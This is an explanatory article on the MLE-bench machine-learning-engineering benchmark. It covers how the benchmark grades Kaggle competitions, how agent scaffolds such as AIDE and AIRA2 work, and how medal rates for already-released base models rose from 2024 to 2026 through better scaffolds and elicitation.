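# How scores on ML research benchmarks rise after a model is released, and what causes the rise

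## MLE-bench, base models and scaffolds

MLE-bench tests how well AI agents do machine learning engineering, which involves preparing a dataset, training a model on it, checking its predictions, and trying again. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where companies and research groups post datasets with prediction problems and people compete for the best score. OpenAI released the benchmark on 10 October 2024. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed it partly as a safety measurement, because an agent that can do this work unaided might speed up AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track abilities of this kind under their safety policies.

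The best agent of October 2024 won medals in about 17% of the MLE-bench competitions. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's ScienceFlow Team, 2026) reported 70.2%. Part of that rise came with newer language models, and part came from independent teams that wrote better software around a model already available to the public. This second kind of progress is a problem for a developer that measured the model before releasing it, because the score rises without any change to the model.

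An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained language model, such as OpenAI's o1-preview or Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, which on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that prompts the base model, runs the code it writes, stores the results and determines what to try next. Some researchers call this software a harness, as in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and writing a good scaffold is a large part of it.

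### From a live competition to an offline test

In a live Kaggle competition, entrants download training examples with answers and test examples without them, then upload predictions, which Kaggle scores against the hidden test answers. Kaggle often never publishes those answers, even after the competition closes, which is the main obstacle to reproducing a competition offline. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split a new test set off from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and withheld its answers from the agent.

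MLE-bench departed from holding out a tenth of the training data where that made no sense. The New York taxi fare competition has 55 million training rows and an original test set of 9,914, so MLE-bench held out the same number. The Vesuvius competition, about finding ink in ancient scrolls, has three training samples, and MLE-bench moved one into the test set. Kaggle had released the test answers for a competition on toxic comments, so the original split could stay.

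Chan and colleagues selected the 75 competitions in MLE-bench from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They excluded those organised by Kaggle's users, then screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to present-day engineering and for whether they could reproduce the grading. At least two engineers looked at each of the 75.

Each competition has a grading script that computes the original contest's metric and looks up where the score would have placed among the human teams. The script uses Kaggle's private leaderboard because entrants sometimes overfit to the public one. During a run, the agent can use a local server to check that its submission file has a valid format, with no limit on the number of checks, but the server returns no score.

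The thresholds for medals are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 200 thus earn at least bronze, the top 100 at least silver and the top 14 gold. The bronze cutoff doesn't jump where the brackets meet (40% of 250 teams is 100 teams, and so is 10% of 1,000), but the standard for bronze varies considerably with the size of the field. Finishing 100th earns bronze in a field of 250, where it means beating 60% of the entrants, and in a field of 1,000, where it means beating 90%.

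The main score is the medal rate, the share of competition runs that reach at least the bronze threshold. Because agents' results vary between runs, Chan and colleagues ran theirs with at least three seeds (independent runs) per competition and reported the mean with its standard error. For example, ScienceFlow's three runs won medals in 54, 53 and 51 of the 75 competitions (72.0%, 70.7% and 68.0%), giving a mean of 70.2% with a standard error of 1.2 points. The standard error reflects only the variation between runs, and a different set of 75 competitions might well give a different medal rate.

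Chan and colleagues also sorted the competitions into tiers by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. Low means under two hours (22 competitions), Medium two to ten (38) and High more than ten (15). The Low tier also serves as MLE-bench Lite, which has 158 GB of data compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. OpenAI uses a different subset, of 30 competitions, in its system cards for new models. The tiers measure labour, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to win a medal. The best agent of 2024 won medals in 34.3% of Low runs, but its rate was slightly higher in High runs (10.0%) than in Medium runs (8.8%).

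The default allowance for one attempt is 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics card (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. A single pass through all 75 competitions therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours. With o1-preview as the base model, a pass also uses about 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and 15 million output tokens. Nobody enforces the allowance, but Chan and colleagues ask developers to report departures from it. Departures are common; ScienceFlow, for example, had up to two GPUs per run.

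The rules require an agent to train a separate model to make the predictions, so that it can't submit answers memorized during its own training. They also forbid it from looking up other people's solutions. Chan and colleagues supply a tool that searches an agent's logs for violations, and another that compares its code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition and flags anything more than 60% similar.

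The comparison with humans is rough because the agents are tested on a different test set from the human entrants, they have newer tools than people had in, say, 2013, and a few competitions' data files later turned out to leak answers.

### One run of AIDE

AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) was the strongest scaffold of 2024. Weco AI built it for Kaggle-style problems, and *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the base of most later agents in the field. Weco publishes the code and invites researchers to swap in other search rules or base models.

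*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole task as a search through possible programs. The agent looks for the script s* with the highest h(s), where h(s) is the score that script s gets on validation data (or the lowest, if the metric is an error). It can't try every script, so it builds a tree in which each node is a complete Python script with its score, and each branch leads from a script to a revised version of it.

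A run begins with a prompt that contains the competition's description, a short preview of the data (row counts, column names) and the time available. The base model returns a brief plan and a single Python file that carries it out, and AIDE runs the file. The script holds back part of the training data, trains a model on the rest, and prints a validation score, which measures how well the model predicts the held-back part. It also writes predictions for the real test examples to a submission file. A language model then reads the printed output and reports whether the script crashed and, if not, the validation score.

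A hard-coded rule picks the next move:

1. If the tree has fewer first drafts than a preset number, the base model writes another from scratch.
2. If a broken script remains within reach, the base model gets its code and error message and repairs it, keeping the general approach.
3. If neither applies, the base model makes exactly one change to the best working script, such as a different optimiser, so that any movement in the score has a single explanation.

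The loop then repeats. To keep each new prompt short, AIDE includes a summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the full history. In the MLE-bench runs, AIDE could make up to 20 repairs in a row, run a single script for up to nine hours, and try up to 500 scripts.

*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for watching this happen. The runs in the paper had a smaller budget of five drafts and 30 scripts. In one run, script 8 failed because it called XGBRegressor, a predictor the environment did not have. Script 11 replaced it with GradientBoostingRegressor, a similar predictor. Script 28 got the best score of the run.

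When the time runs out, AIDE submits the predictions of the script with the best validation score. The grader compares them with the withheld answers only after they are submitted. The best script on validation data isn't always the best on the test. Chan and colleagues graded AIDE's current best script every hour during one long experiment and found that the number of medals sometimes fell, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing. Another drawback of always improving the top-scoring script is that nearly every solution can descend from one draft, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found when it followed AIDE through a task from another benchmark.

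### The scores of October 2024

Chan and colleagues ran one base model, GPT-4o, in three scaffolds, and then ran four base models in AIDE. For these six agents, the medal rates on the benchmark's public leaderboard differ from the paper's by less than one point, and the ranking is the same. Later entries are listed alongside the leaderboard figures.

| Scaffold | Base model | Valid submissions, Chan and colleagues | Medal rate, Chan and colleagues | Medal rate, leaderboard |
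|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 17.1% |

GPT-4o's leaderboard medal rate ranges from 1.6% to 8.6% depending on the scaffold. With the AIDE scaffold fixed, the rate ranges from 3.3% to 17.1% depending on the base model. The highest rate is about five times the lowest in both comparisons, but this similarity shouldn't be given much weight because it depends on which scaffolds and models Chan and colleagues chose. The variation across scaffolds does show that the base model alone doesn't determine the score.

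The scaffold mattered so much because MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that give the base model tools and let it choose what to do, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours were up. With MLAB and OpenHands, GPT-4o often stopped early, sometimes within the first few minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. In MLAB it also opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

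The rates of valid submissions fit this account. GPT-4o produced a valid submission about as often in OpenHands as in AIDE, and not much less often in MLAB. But about 2% of its valid submissions won a medal in MLAB, compared with 8% in OpenHands and 16% in AIDE. Most of the difference between scaffolds therefore came from the quality of the submissions, as one would expect if persistence was the cause. Within AIDE, switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview raised the rate of valid submissions from 54.9% to 82.8%, while the share of those that won medals rose only from 16% to 20%. So a good part of o1-preview's lead came from producing valid submissions more often.

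Some of the smaller gaps mean little. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o 36 times and with o1-preview 16 times, but ran the other agents only three times each. Claude's 7.6% has a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too large to rank it against GPT-4o. The comparisons also don't fully isolate the models, because GPT-4o read each script's output in all four AIDE rows, whichever model wrote the code. Chan and colleagues expected this to make very little difference, since the job is mostly formatting.

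The bigger limitation is that the table covers only six of the twelve possible pairings of three scaffolds and four base models. It doesn't show what o1-preview would have scored in OpenHands, or whether a good scaffold matters less (or more) for a stronger model. Jiang and colleagues offer a partial answer. On MLE-bench Lite, o1-preview still benefited from a scaffold despite being a strong model, winning medals in 7.6% of runs without AIDE and 36.4% with it. Several of them work for Weco, which sells a product based on AIDE, but the figure with AIDE is close to the 34.3% that Chan and colleagues measured on the same tier.

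All of these numbers are two years old and describe the start of the rise. An agent that scored 17% would be far behind today's agents.

### What can change after release

Training sets a base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Once a developer has fixed them, anyone with access to the model can still change the agent by writing a new scaffold, adding a second base model to check the first, or rewording the prompts. They can also allow the agent more hours, GPUs or attempts, or let it reach information that reveals the answers, deliberately or not.

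In slides for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Chan and colleagues classed longer runs and repeated attempts as "elicitation" and warned that it is easy to underestimate what a model can do. In their own results, o1-preview in AIDE won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions when given eight attempts at each, double its rate with one attempt, with no change to the model or the scaffold.

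Later teams tended to introduce a new scaffold and a newer base model together. Tam and colleagues point out that a scaffold also combines several mechanisms whose separate contributions are hard to make out. The best agent of 2024 won medals in 17% of the competitions, and an agent of 2026 won them in 70%. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the base model, the scaffold, extra hardware, longer runs or leaked answers, and how much of it someone could have achieved with a model that was already public.

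## How scores rose for models already released

For seven months after OpenAI released MLE-bench, its leaderboard showed only the six agents that Chan and colleagues had tested. Outside teams then added 20 entries between May 2025 and February 2026. The teams named the base models for 19 of these entries, and all of those models were already available to the public. The table lists the entries that raised the record, except two whose teams acknowledged using leaked test answers.

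| Date | Agent | Team | Base model | Medal rate | Code public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2024 | AIDE | Weco AI, run by OpenAI | o1-preview | 17.1% | yes |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | Microsoft | o1-preview | 22.4% | yes |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | Meta | o3 | 31.6% | yes |
| 28 Jul 2025 | Neo | Neo (start-up) | undisclosed | 34.2% | no |
| 12 Sep 2025 | InternAgent | Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | no |
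| 6 Oct 2025 | Operand ensemble | Operand (start-up) | GPT-5 | 39.6% | no |
| 10 Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Baidu | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.6% | no |
| 10 Nov 2025 | Thesis | Thesis (start-up) | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% | no |
| 7 Dec 2025 | Leeroo | Leeroo (start-up) | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 50.7% | yes |
| 16 Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | no |
| 27 Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Baidu | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.6% | no |
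| 5 Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Fractal | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 61.3% | no |

The record rose by 44 points in 15 months. More than half of that rise came in twelve weeks, when the best agent's medal rate went from 36.4% of runs at the start of October 2025 to 59.6% by 27 December. Five of the eleven improvements (R&D-Agent, InternAgent, Operand, Famou-Agent 2.0 and PiEvolve) used a base model already on the leaderboard. The other named models were new to the leaderboard and usually came with a new scaffold. R&D-Agent held the record for one day before Meta beat it with an agent that used o3, a newer OpenAI model.

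After January the record moved in small steps until late spring. In February, Google's Cloud AI Research group took first place with MARS+, the stronger version of MARS, which scored 62.7% (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *MARS*). *AIBuildAI* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California San Diego, reported 63.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper counts this as first place on the leaderboard of 18 March, which is correct only if the 77.8% from Disarray, a start-up, is excluded as one of the two entries with leaked answers. Baidu followed with 64.4% after moving Famou-Agent 2.0 to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. Machine Heart, a Chinese technology outlet, places that submission after 23 March in *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot on the AI Agent*.

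*AIBuildAI-2* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger rise on 27 May, to 70.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. Two later papers reported similar scores with 24 hours per competition. *ScienceFlow* reached its 70.2% in August with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) matched 70.7% in November, using Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and review the code and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supervise.

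Two higher scores come with qualifications. Pro² Agent reached 76.0% when it had 48 hours instead of 24. *Praxist* (2026) reported 80.0% in August with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it counts whichever attempt the official grader scored highest on each competition, whereas AIDE, for example, has to choose its submission without seeing that score. Praxist's developers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8 and got 73.3%. They don't compare either result with the leaderboard, because the conditions differ. Each Praxist and Pro² figure comes from a single pass through the 75 competitions, so it has no standard error.

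Teams have also overlooked each other's results. ScienceFlow's developers reported a 4.9-point lead over the best earlier score, which they took to be the 65.3% that *MLEvolve* (2026) reached with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 hours. They missed AIBuildAI-2's 70.7% from three months before. Chen and colleagues call Pro² Agent's 76.0% the highest rate on the full benchmark, although Praxist's 80.0% was already public. The best-supported figure for late 2026 is about 70% for an agent with 24 hours and one or two GPUs.

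A rising medal rate on old competitions could partly reflect skill specific to MLE-bench. To check this on a small scale, AIBuildAI-2's developers entered three agents in a live Kaggle competition on predicting heart disease, against 4,370 human teams. AIBuildAI-2 came 288th, which would earn bronze under MLE-bench's thresholds. AIBuildAI came 2,071st and MLEvolve 2,893rd, the same order as their medal rates at the time, but only about 0.001 separated the best of the three scores from the worst on a scale from 0 to 1. In a drug-discovery contest with 103 teams, AIBuildAI-2 came 40th, MLEvolve 53rd and AIBuildAI 61st. The newest agent's advantage therefore carried over to new problems in both contests, but the order of the two older agents didn't.

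### The same scores grouped by base model

The record reflects both better software and newer models. Grouping the entries by base model shows post-release growth more directly. Post-release growth is the rise in the best score reached with one fixed base model after it became public. Each chain in the table runs from the first full MLE-bench score on the leaderboard to a later, higher one. The release month is when the developer first made the model public, including as a preview.

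| Base model | Released | First score | Later best | Points gained | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 17.12 (AIDE, 8 Oct 2024) | 22.40 (R&D-Agent, 14 May 2025) | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 29.33 (ML-Master, 17 Jun 2025) | 36.44 (InternAgent, 12 Sep 2025) | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Mar 2025 | 43.56 (Famou-Agent, 10 Oct 2025) | 59.56 (Famou-Agent 2.0, 27 Dec 2025) | 16.0 | 6.2 |
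| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, to January | Nov 2025 | 50.67 (Leeroo, 7 Dec 2025) | 61.33 (PiEvolve, 5 Jan 2026) | 10.7 | 11 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, to spring | Nov 2025 | 50.67 (Leeroo, 7 Dec 2025) | 64.44 (Famou-Agent 2.0, after 23 Mar 2026) | 13.8 | 4.0 at most |

These gains are too large to be luck. Each is at least five times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, although most of these agents' standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs. The agents compared in each row had the same number of hours per competition (12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 24 for the others), but the leaderboard doesn't record their hardware.

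The extra medals came mostly from easier competitions. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent won about four more medals per pass than AIDE, nearly three of them in the Low tier. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, Baidu's second version won twelve more than its first, eight of them in the Medium tier. In the 15 High-tier competitions, no chain gained more than about one medal per pass. The best High-tier rate on the leaderboard without acknowledged leakage rose from 11.7% in October 2024 to 46.7% in 2026. Most of that rise happened between chains, when teams changed the model and the scaffold together. *Praxist* reported higher High-tier rates off the leaderboard, 60.0% for its own agent and 53.3% for Claude Code.

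The monthly rates increase from one model to the next, partly because more people were working on the benchmark. Teams submitted seven entries from May to September 2025 and 13 in the next five months. The o1-preview chain has only two scores, seven months apart, with a long stretch between them when nobody submitted anything. Its rate of 0.7 points a month may be low more because little effort went into the model than because there was little to gain.

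The Gemini-2.5-Pro rate depends almost entirely on one submission. Baidu's first version scored 43.6% in October 2025. Google's researchers, using the same model, reached 38.7% in early November with a 12-hour limit and 44.0% on 25 November with 24 hours. The best score had therefore risen by 0.4 points in six weeks, or about 0.3 a month. Baidu's second version then added 15.6 points. Baidu had not published the code when it submitted either version, so other teams couldn't rerun the agent to see where the gain came from.

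That submission also shows how much an older model's score can rise after its successor is released. Google released Gemini-3-Pro-Preview in November, and Leeroo's agent scored 50.7% with it on 7 December. Twenty days later, Baidu scored nine points higher with the older Gemini-2.5-Pro. Google's MARS, without the extra hardware of MARS+, reached 56.0% with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, also below Baidu's result. If the newer model is in fact stronger, comparing the two by the best agent available for each at the end of December would have ranked them in the wrong order.

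With Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best score rose by 10.7 points in the first 29 days of the chain, then by 3.1 over the next eleven weeks or more. The early rate is uncertain because Leeroo and Fractal did not complete all of their runs and the leaderboard counts missing runs as failures, so both scores may be too low. Both agents also used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for some of their parts, so their medals can't be credited to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview alone.

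Three other models have enough entries for a comparison, and their chains are less impressive:

- **o3:** Meta scored 31.6% in May 2025. Microsoft's R&D-Agent, which combined o3 with GPT-4.1, scored 30.2% in August, so the best score for o3 did not rise at all.
- **GPT-5:** R&D-Agent scored 35.1% on 26 September 2025 and Operand 39.6% ten days later. Operand had twice the hours and some help from other models, and a gap of ten days is too short to give a meaningful monthly rate.
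- **Claude Opus 4.6:** AIBuildAI's 63.1% dates from the spring of 2026. The best later figure, which ScienceFlow's developers include in their comparison, is 64.9% from an agent called Iris in August. That is a gain of 1.8 points in roughly four months, although Iris had 12 hours per competition and AIBuildAI had 24.

Post-release growth therefore ranges from nothing to 16 points in the chains available, and an average of the monthly rates would be a poor forecast for the next model. The significance of a one-point gain also depends on the starting score. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of previously missed medals that the later agent won. R&D-Agent won about 6% of the medals that AIDE missed with o1-preview, InternAgent about 10% of those that ML-Master missed with DeepSeek-R1, and Famou-Agent 2.0 about 28% of those that its first version missed. The chains rank in the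 same order by this measure as by monthly rate, but the differences between them are smaller.

Entries that list the same model may have used different versions of it, because developers sometimes update a model and keep its name. DeepSeek released a new version of R1 in May 2025, after the original January release but before the first entry in its chain, and the leaderboard lists the model for both ML-Master and InternAgent as "deepseek-r1". If ML-Master used the January version and InternAgent used the May version, part of the 7.1-point difference came from the model update. Google also replaced its first preview of Gemini-2.5-Pro with a stable version in June 2025, but this matters less because every entry with that model came at least three months later.

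### Who made the gains, and how soon

Large technology companies, university groups and start-ups have all held the record, most of them using a model developed by someone else. Among the leaderboard entries up to February 2026, Google's two with Gemini-2.5-Pro are the clearest case of a developer improving its own model's score, but Baidu, a competitor, scored far higher with the same model. A developer can't assume that its own staff will find out what a released model can do.

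Money isn't much of a barrier either. Praxist's developers put their model fees for all 75 competitions at about $3,050, compared with $38,370 for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Even in the most expensive case, ScienceFlow's fees averaged less than $4.50 per competition, counted up to the first medal, or to the end of the run if there was none. GPUs cost extra, but a start-up or a university department can afford work on this scale.

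A model's highest known score has usually come several months after its release. The lag was about eight months for o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, nine for Gemini-2.5-Pro and at least four for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. It was two months for GPT-5 and only one for o3. These are minimum figures, since a new agent could still beat any of the scores.

Teams have started to report their first results with a new model sooner after its release. ML-Master's score with DeepSeek-R1 came five months after the model's release, and Baidu's first score with Gemini-2.5-Pro came more than six months after. By December 2025, Leeroo and the ML-Master team were both reporting full results within a month of their base model's release. They already had scaffolds to put a new model into, or at least published ones to learn from. If this continues, more of the rise in scores will happen in the first weeks after a model's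 release, when its developer has had little time to watch how people use it.

Published code makes it easier to build on someone else's gain. Eight of the 20 outside entries up to February 2026 came with source code: all three of R&D-Agent's, AIRA-dojo, ML-Master, Leeroo, MLEvolve and LoongFlow (the second of the two entries with leaked answers). The teams behind the other twelve supplied grading reports, so readers can check which competitions an agent won but can't run the agent. Some code came out later. For instance, ScienceFlow's developers list ML-Master 2.0 and PiEvolve as open source, although neither had public code when it joined the leaderboard. The largest gain in the table was for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and it is one of the hardest to examine because none of that model's four entries came with code.

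### What the chains leave out

A model's reported scores stop rising when teams stop using it, which can happen long before the model reaches its limit. The leaderboard ranks agents by medal rate regardless of which model they use, so a team that wants first place has a reason to switch to the newest model. Microsoft's team used o1-preview in May 2025, o3 in August and GPT-5 in September. Nobody entered o1-preview again after May 2025, and no entry pairs it with the scaffolds that won more than half the medals later that year. The best score reported for o1-preview in its first eight months was 22.4%, and the model might do considerably better with 2026 software.

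The Gemini-2.5-Pro chain suggests how much improvement could be missed when researchers move to a newer model. If Baidu had switched to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview as soon as it came out, the best known score for Gemini-2.5-Pro would have stayed at 44.0% instead of rising 15.6 points in December. DeepSeek-R1 or o3 may have similar gains that nobody has looked for. A developer can stop further gains by withdrawing a model from sale, but this doesn't work for DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can keep a copy of its published weights.

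The chains also miss work that wasn't tested on the full benchmark. Google Research's *MLE-STAR*, the forerunner of Google's two Gemini-2.5-Pro entries, won medals in 63% of the competitions in MLE-bench Lite, but Lite has only 22 competitions, so that score can't go into a chain of scores on all 75. Companies may also have private agents that do better than anything on the leaderboard. And a team that tries an old model and fails to beat the existing score has little reason to submit the result, so the leaderboard is better evidence of successful attempts than of how many teams tried.

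The first score in a chain is measured under different conditions from the model's pre-release score. Developers test a model with their own scaffold, sometimes on a different set of competitions, and sometimes before they have finished training it. An outside team starts after release, works on its scaffold for weeks or months, and submits when it has a result worth showing, so its first entry already includes a good deal of elicitation. For example, ML-Master's 29.3% with DeepSeek-R1 came from a scaffold designed for this kind of task, and no leaderboard entry shows what DeepSeek-R1 would have scored in AIDE in January 2025.

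The size of the gain can depend heavily on which score is used as the starting point. The series of scores for o1-preview comes closest to starting at release, because OpenAI ran the first test itself and published the result within a month, but that first score already included the benefit of AIDE. R&D-Agent later reached 48.2% on MLE-bench Lite with the same model. That is 12 points above AIDE's score on Lite and about 41 points above the 7.6% that o1-preview scored without AIDE.

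For most models, the chains therefore probably understate the growth since the developer's own tests. But a developer with more computing power and early access could have scored higher in private than the first outside team did in public. Part of the apparent growth on the leaderboard would then be outside teams catching up with the developer's private result.

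## What the later scaffolds do differently

AIDE, the best scaffold of 2024, falls well behind its successors even with a recent base model. While testing MARS, Chen and colleagues at Google ran AIDE with Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, and it won medals in 15.6% and 17.8% of runs in the High tier. On the leaderboard, the first version of Baidu's Famou-Agent won medals in 33.3% of runs in that tier with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The comparison is loose because each team used its own machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

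Later scaffolds differ from AIDE in how they search through and score candidate programs, how much work the base model can do before it returns a result, and what they keep from earlier attempts. The best evidence about each difference comes from ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much the score falls.

### Searching through candidate programs

Most later agents replace AIDE's greedy rule with some form of search that also spends time on weaker programs, in case one leads to a better one. According to *ScienceFlow*'s survey of rival systems, MARS uses a tree search that accounts for the resources needed to run programs, Famou-Agent evolves several separate populations of programs, and MLEvolve shares information between distant branches of its search.

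This approach is popular, but it is not entirely clear that it helps. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested it with AIRA-dojo, the Meta system that briefly held the record in May 2025. The paper divides a scaffold into a search policy, which picks the program to work on next, and a set of operators, the fixed prompts that have the base model draft, debug or improve a program. AIDE, for example, combines a greedy policy with a particular set of operators, and either can be changed without changing the other.

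They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced the greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search. This method starts from the root of the tree and keeps moving to the branch with the highest value of

Q(v) + c √( log N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )

Here Q(v) is the average score found so far through program v, N(v) is the number of times the search has visited v, N(u) is the same count for its parent, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term is large for programs the search has rarely visited, and c sets its weight. Toledo and colleagues set c to 0, 0.25 and 0.75 on MLE-bench Lite, and the medal rate barely changed. An evolutionary policy, which keeps a population of programs and replaces the weakest with offspring of the stronger ones, did no better. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also made almost no difference.

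The rewritten operators prompt the base model for simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones as attempts accumulate. When the model is improving a program, its context includes only the other attempts that started from the same program, which discourages it from repeating them. When it is debugging, its context includes the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then redo it. The operators also prompt reasoning models to think at length before answering.

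With DeepSeek-R1 as the base model and the greedy policy unchanged, the better prompts in the new operators raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search raised it to about 47%. The new prompts also made the base model write about twice as much text, so part of the gain may come from extra thinking rather than better instructions.

A larger gain came with no change to the search policy, operators or base model. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of OpenAI's Lite runs and 45.9% of Meta's. Toledo and colleagues credit AIRA-dojo, the environment that runs the agent's code, but Meta's runs also had an H200 graphics card, which has nearly six times the memory of the A10 in the standard setup.

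The same group's next agent relies more heavily on evolution. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran eight workers in parallel, each with its own GPU, and used Gemini-3-Pro-Preview for all the ablations. They tested on MLE-bench-30, the subset from OpenAI's system cards, and their main measure was percentile rank, the position a submission would have taken on the human leaderboard. For a submission ranked R among N entries it is

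P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

Percentile rank shows progress that the medal rate doesn't, because an agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard competition usually still earns no medal.

Whenever a worker becomes free, AIRA2 picks an existing program for it to modify. It sorts its N programs by score, gives the best rank 1, and selects program i with probability

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T)

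The setting T controls how strongly selection favors the higher-ranked programs. AIRA2 uses T = 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. With ten programs, the best then has a 45% chance of selection, the second 27%, the third 15%, and the tenth about one in 220,000. At T = 1 the best would have only an 18% chance, and the closer T gets to zero, the closer this chance gets to 100%. Selecting by rank means that differences in the scale of raw scores between competitions don't matter. In 15% of cases AIRA2 picks two parents and has the worker combine them.

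In one AIRA2 run, a non-greedy choice led to a gold medal in a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. AIRA2 gave a good neural network a second quantity to learn, which worsened its score. A greedy search would have dropped the idea, but AIRA2 selected the weaker program anyway. The base model inferred from the program's logs that training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger network for longer, which reached bronze. After borrowing a data preparation method from a much weaker program, the solution reached silver and then gold. None of the agents that Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared with AIRA2 had won a medal in that competition.

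Removing evolution lowered AIRA2's percentile rank at 24 hours from 71.8 to 64.0. The drop grew from 5.2 points at three hours to 10.8 at 72 hours. In this ablation, however, the workers started from scratch every time and had no information from earlier attempts. The experiment therefore measures the value of building on previous programs, which AIDE already did, and doesn't show that evolution beats a greedy search.

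Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared search strategies more directly in *FML-bench*, using tasks outside Kaggle. They ran six agents on 18 research problems in areas such as privacy and fairness. All six used GPT-5.4 as the base model and the same code editor, with 100 experiments per run. The score was the improvement over a published baseline, as a fraction of the metric's full range. Autoresearch, a simple greedy agent, averaged 0.192, and The AI Scientist-v2, which has the most complicated tree search of the six, averaged 0.193. AIDE averaged 0.178, and AIRA's tree search tied for last with 0.132.

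Two of the 18 tasks account for about four-fifths of the gap between the averages for Autoresearch and AIRA, although AIRA also won the fewest head-to-head comparisons. To isolate the search strategy, Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor and supporting tools, which may have lowered some agents' scores more than others'.

They explain the near tie by suggesting that greedy search works well when small changes often help and stalls when they rarely do. To test this, they built an agent that starts with greedy search and branches out once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, the best result, though on the same tasks that had suggested the idea. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier paper on eight tasks, had reported that agents did better when they explored more widely. In the 2026 data, however, the correlation between the variety of an agent's solutions and its improvement was 0.01. On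 this evidence, a cleverer search policy alone explains little of the rise in scores.

### A reliable score to search on

An agent has only its validation scores to guide its search. When it compares hundreds of programs, the one with the highest score is often partly lucky. Toledo and colleagues tracked AIDE over 24 hours and found that its medal rate kept rising when they calculated it from AIDE's own validation scores, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

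They also measured how much the mismatch lowers the agents' scores. They left each search as it was, but submitted the program with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. The medal rate on Lite rose by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent, so the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Using test scores to guide the search as well gave the greedy agents a smaller further gain, and the tree-search and evolutionary agents none. No real entrant could use test scores this way, but the results give a rough idea of how much of Praxist's 80.0% may come from counting the best-graded attempt in each competition.

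A high score can come from a bug as well as from luck, because agents also write the code that grades them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agent's program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A search that accepts such a score will keep the broken program as its best for the rest of the run.

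AIRA2 takes the grading away from the workers. Before the search starts, it divides the labelled data once, at random:

- 80% goes to the workers, who can train on it freely.
- 10% is for scoring programs during the search. The workers see the resulting scores but never the answers.
- 10% is for choosing the final submission, and neither the workers nor the search has access to it before then.

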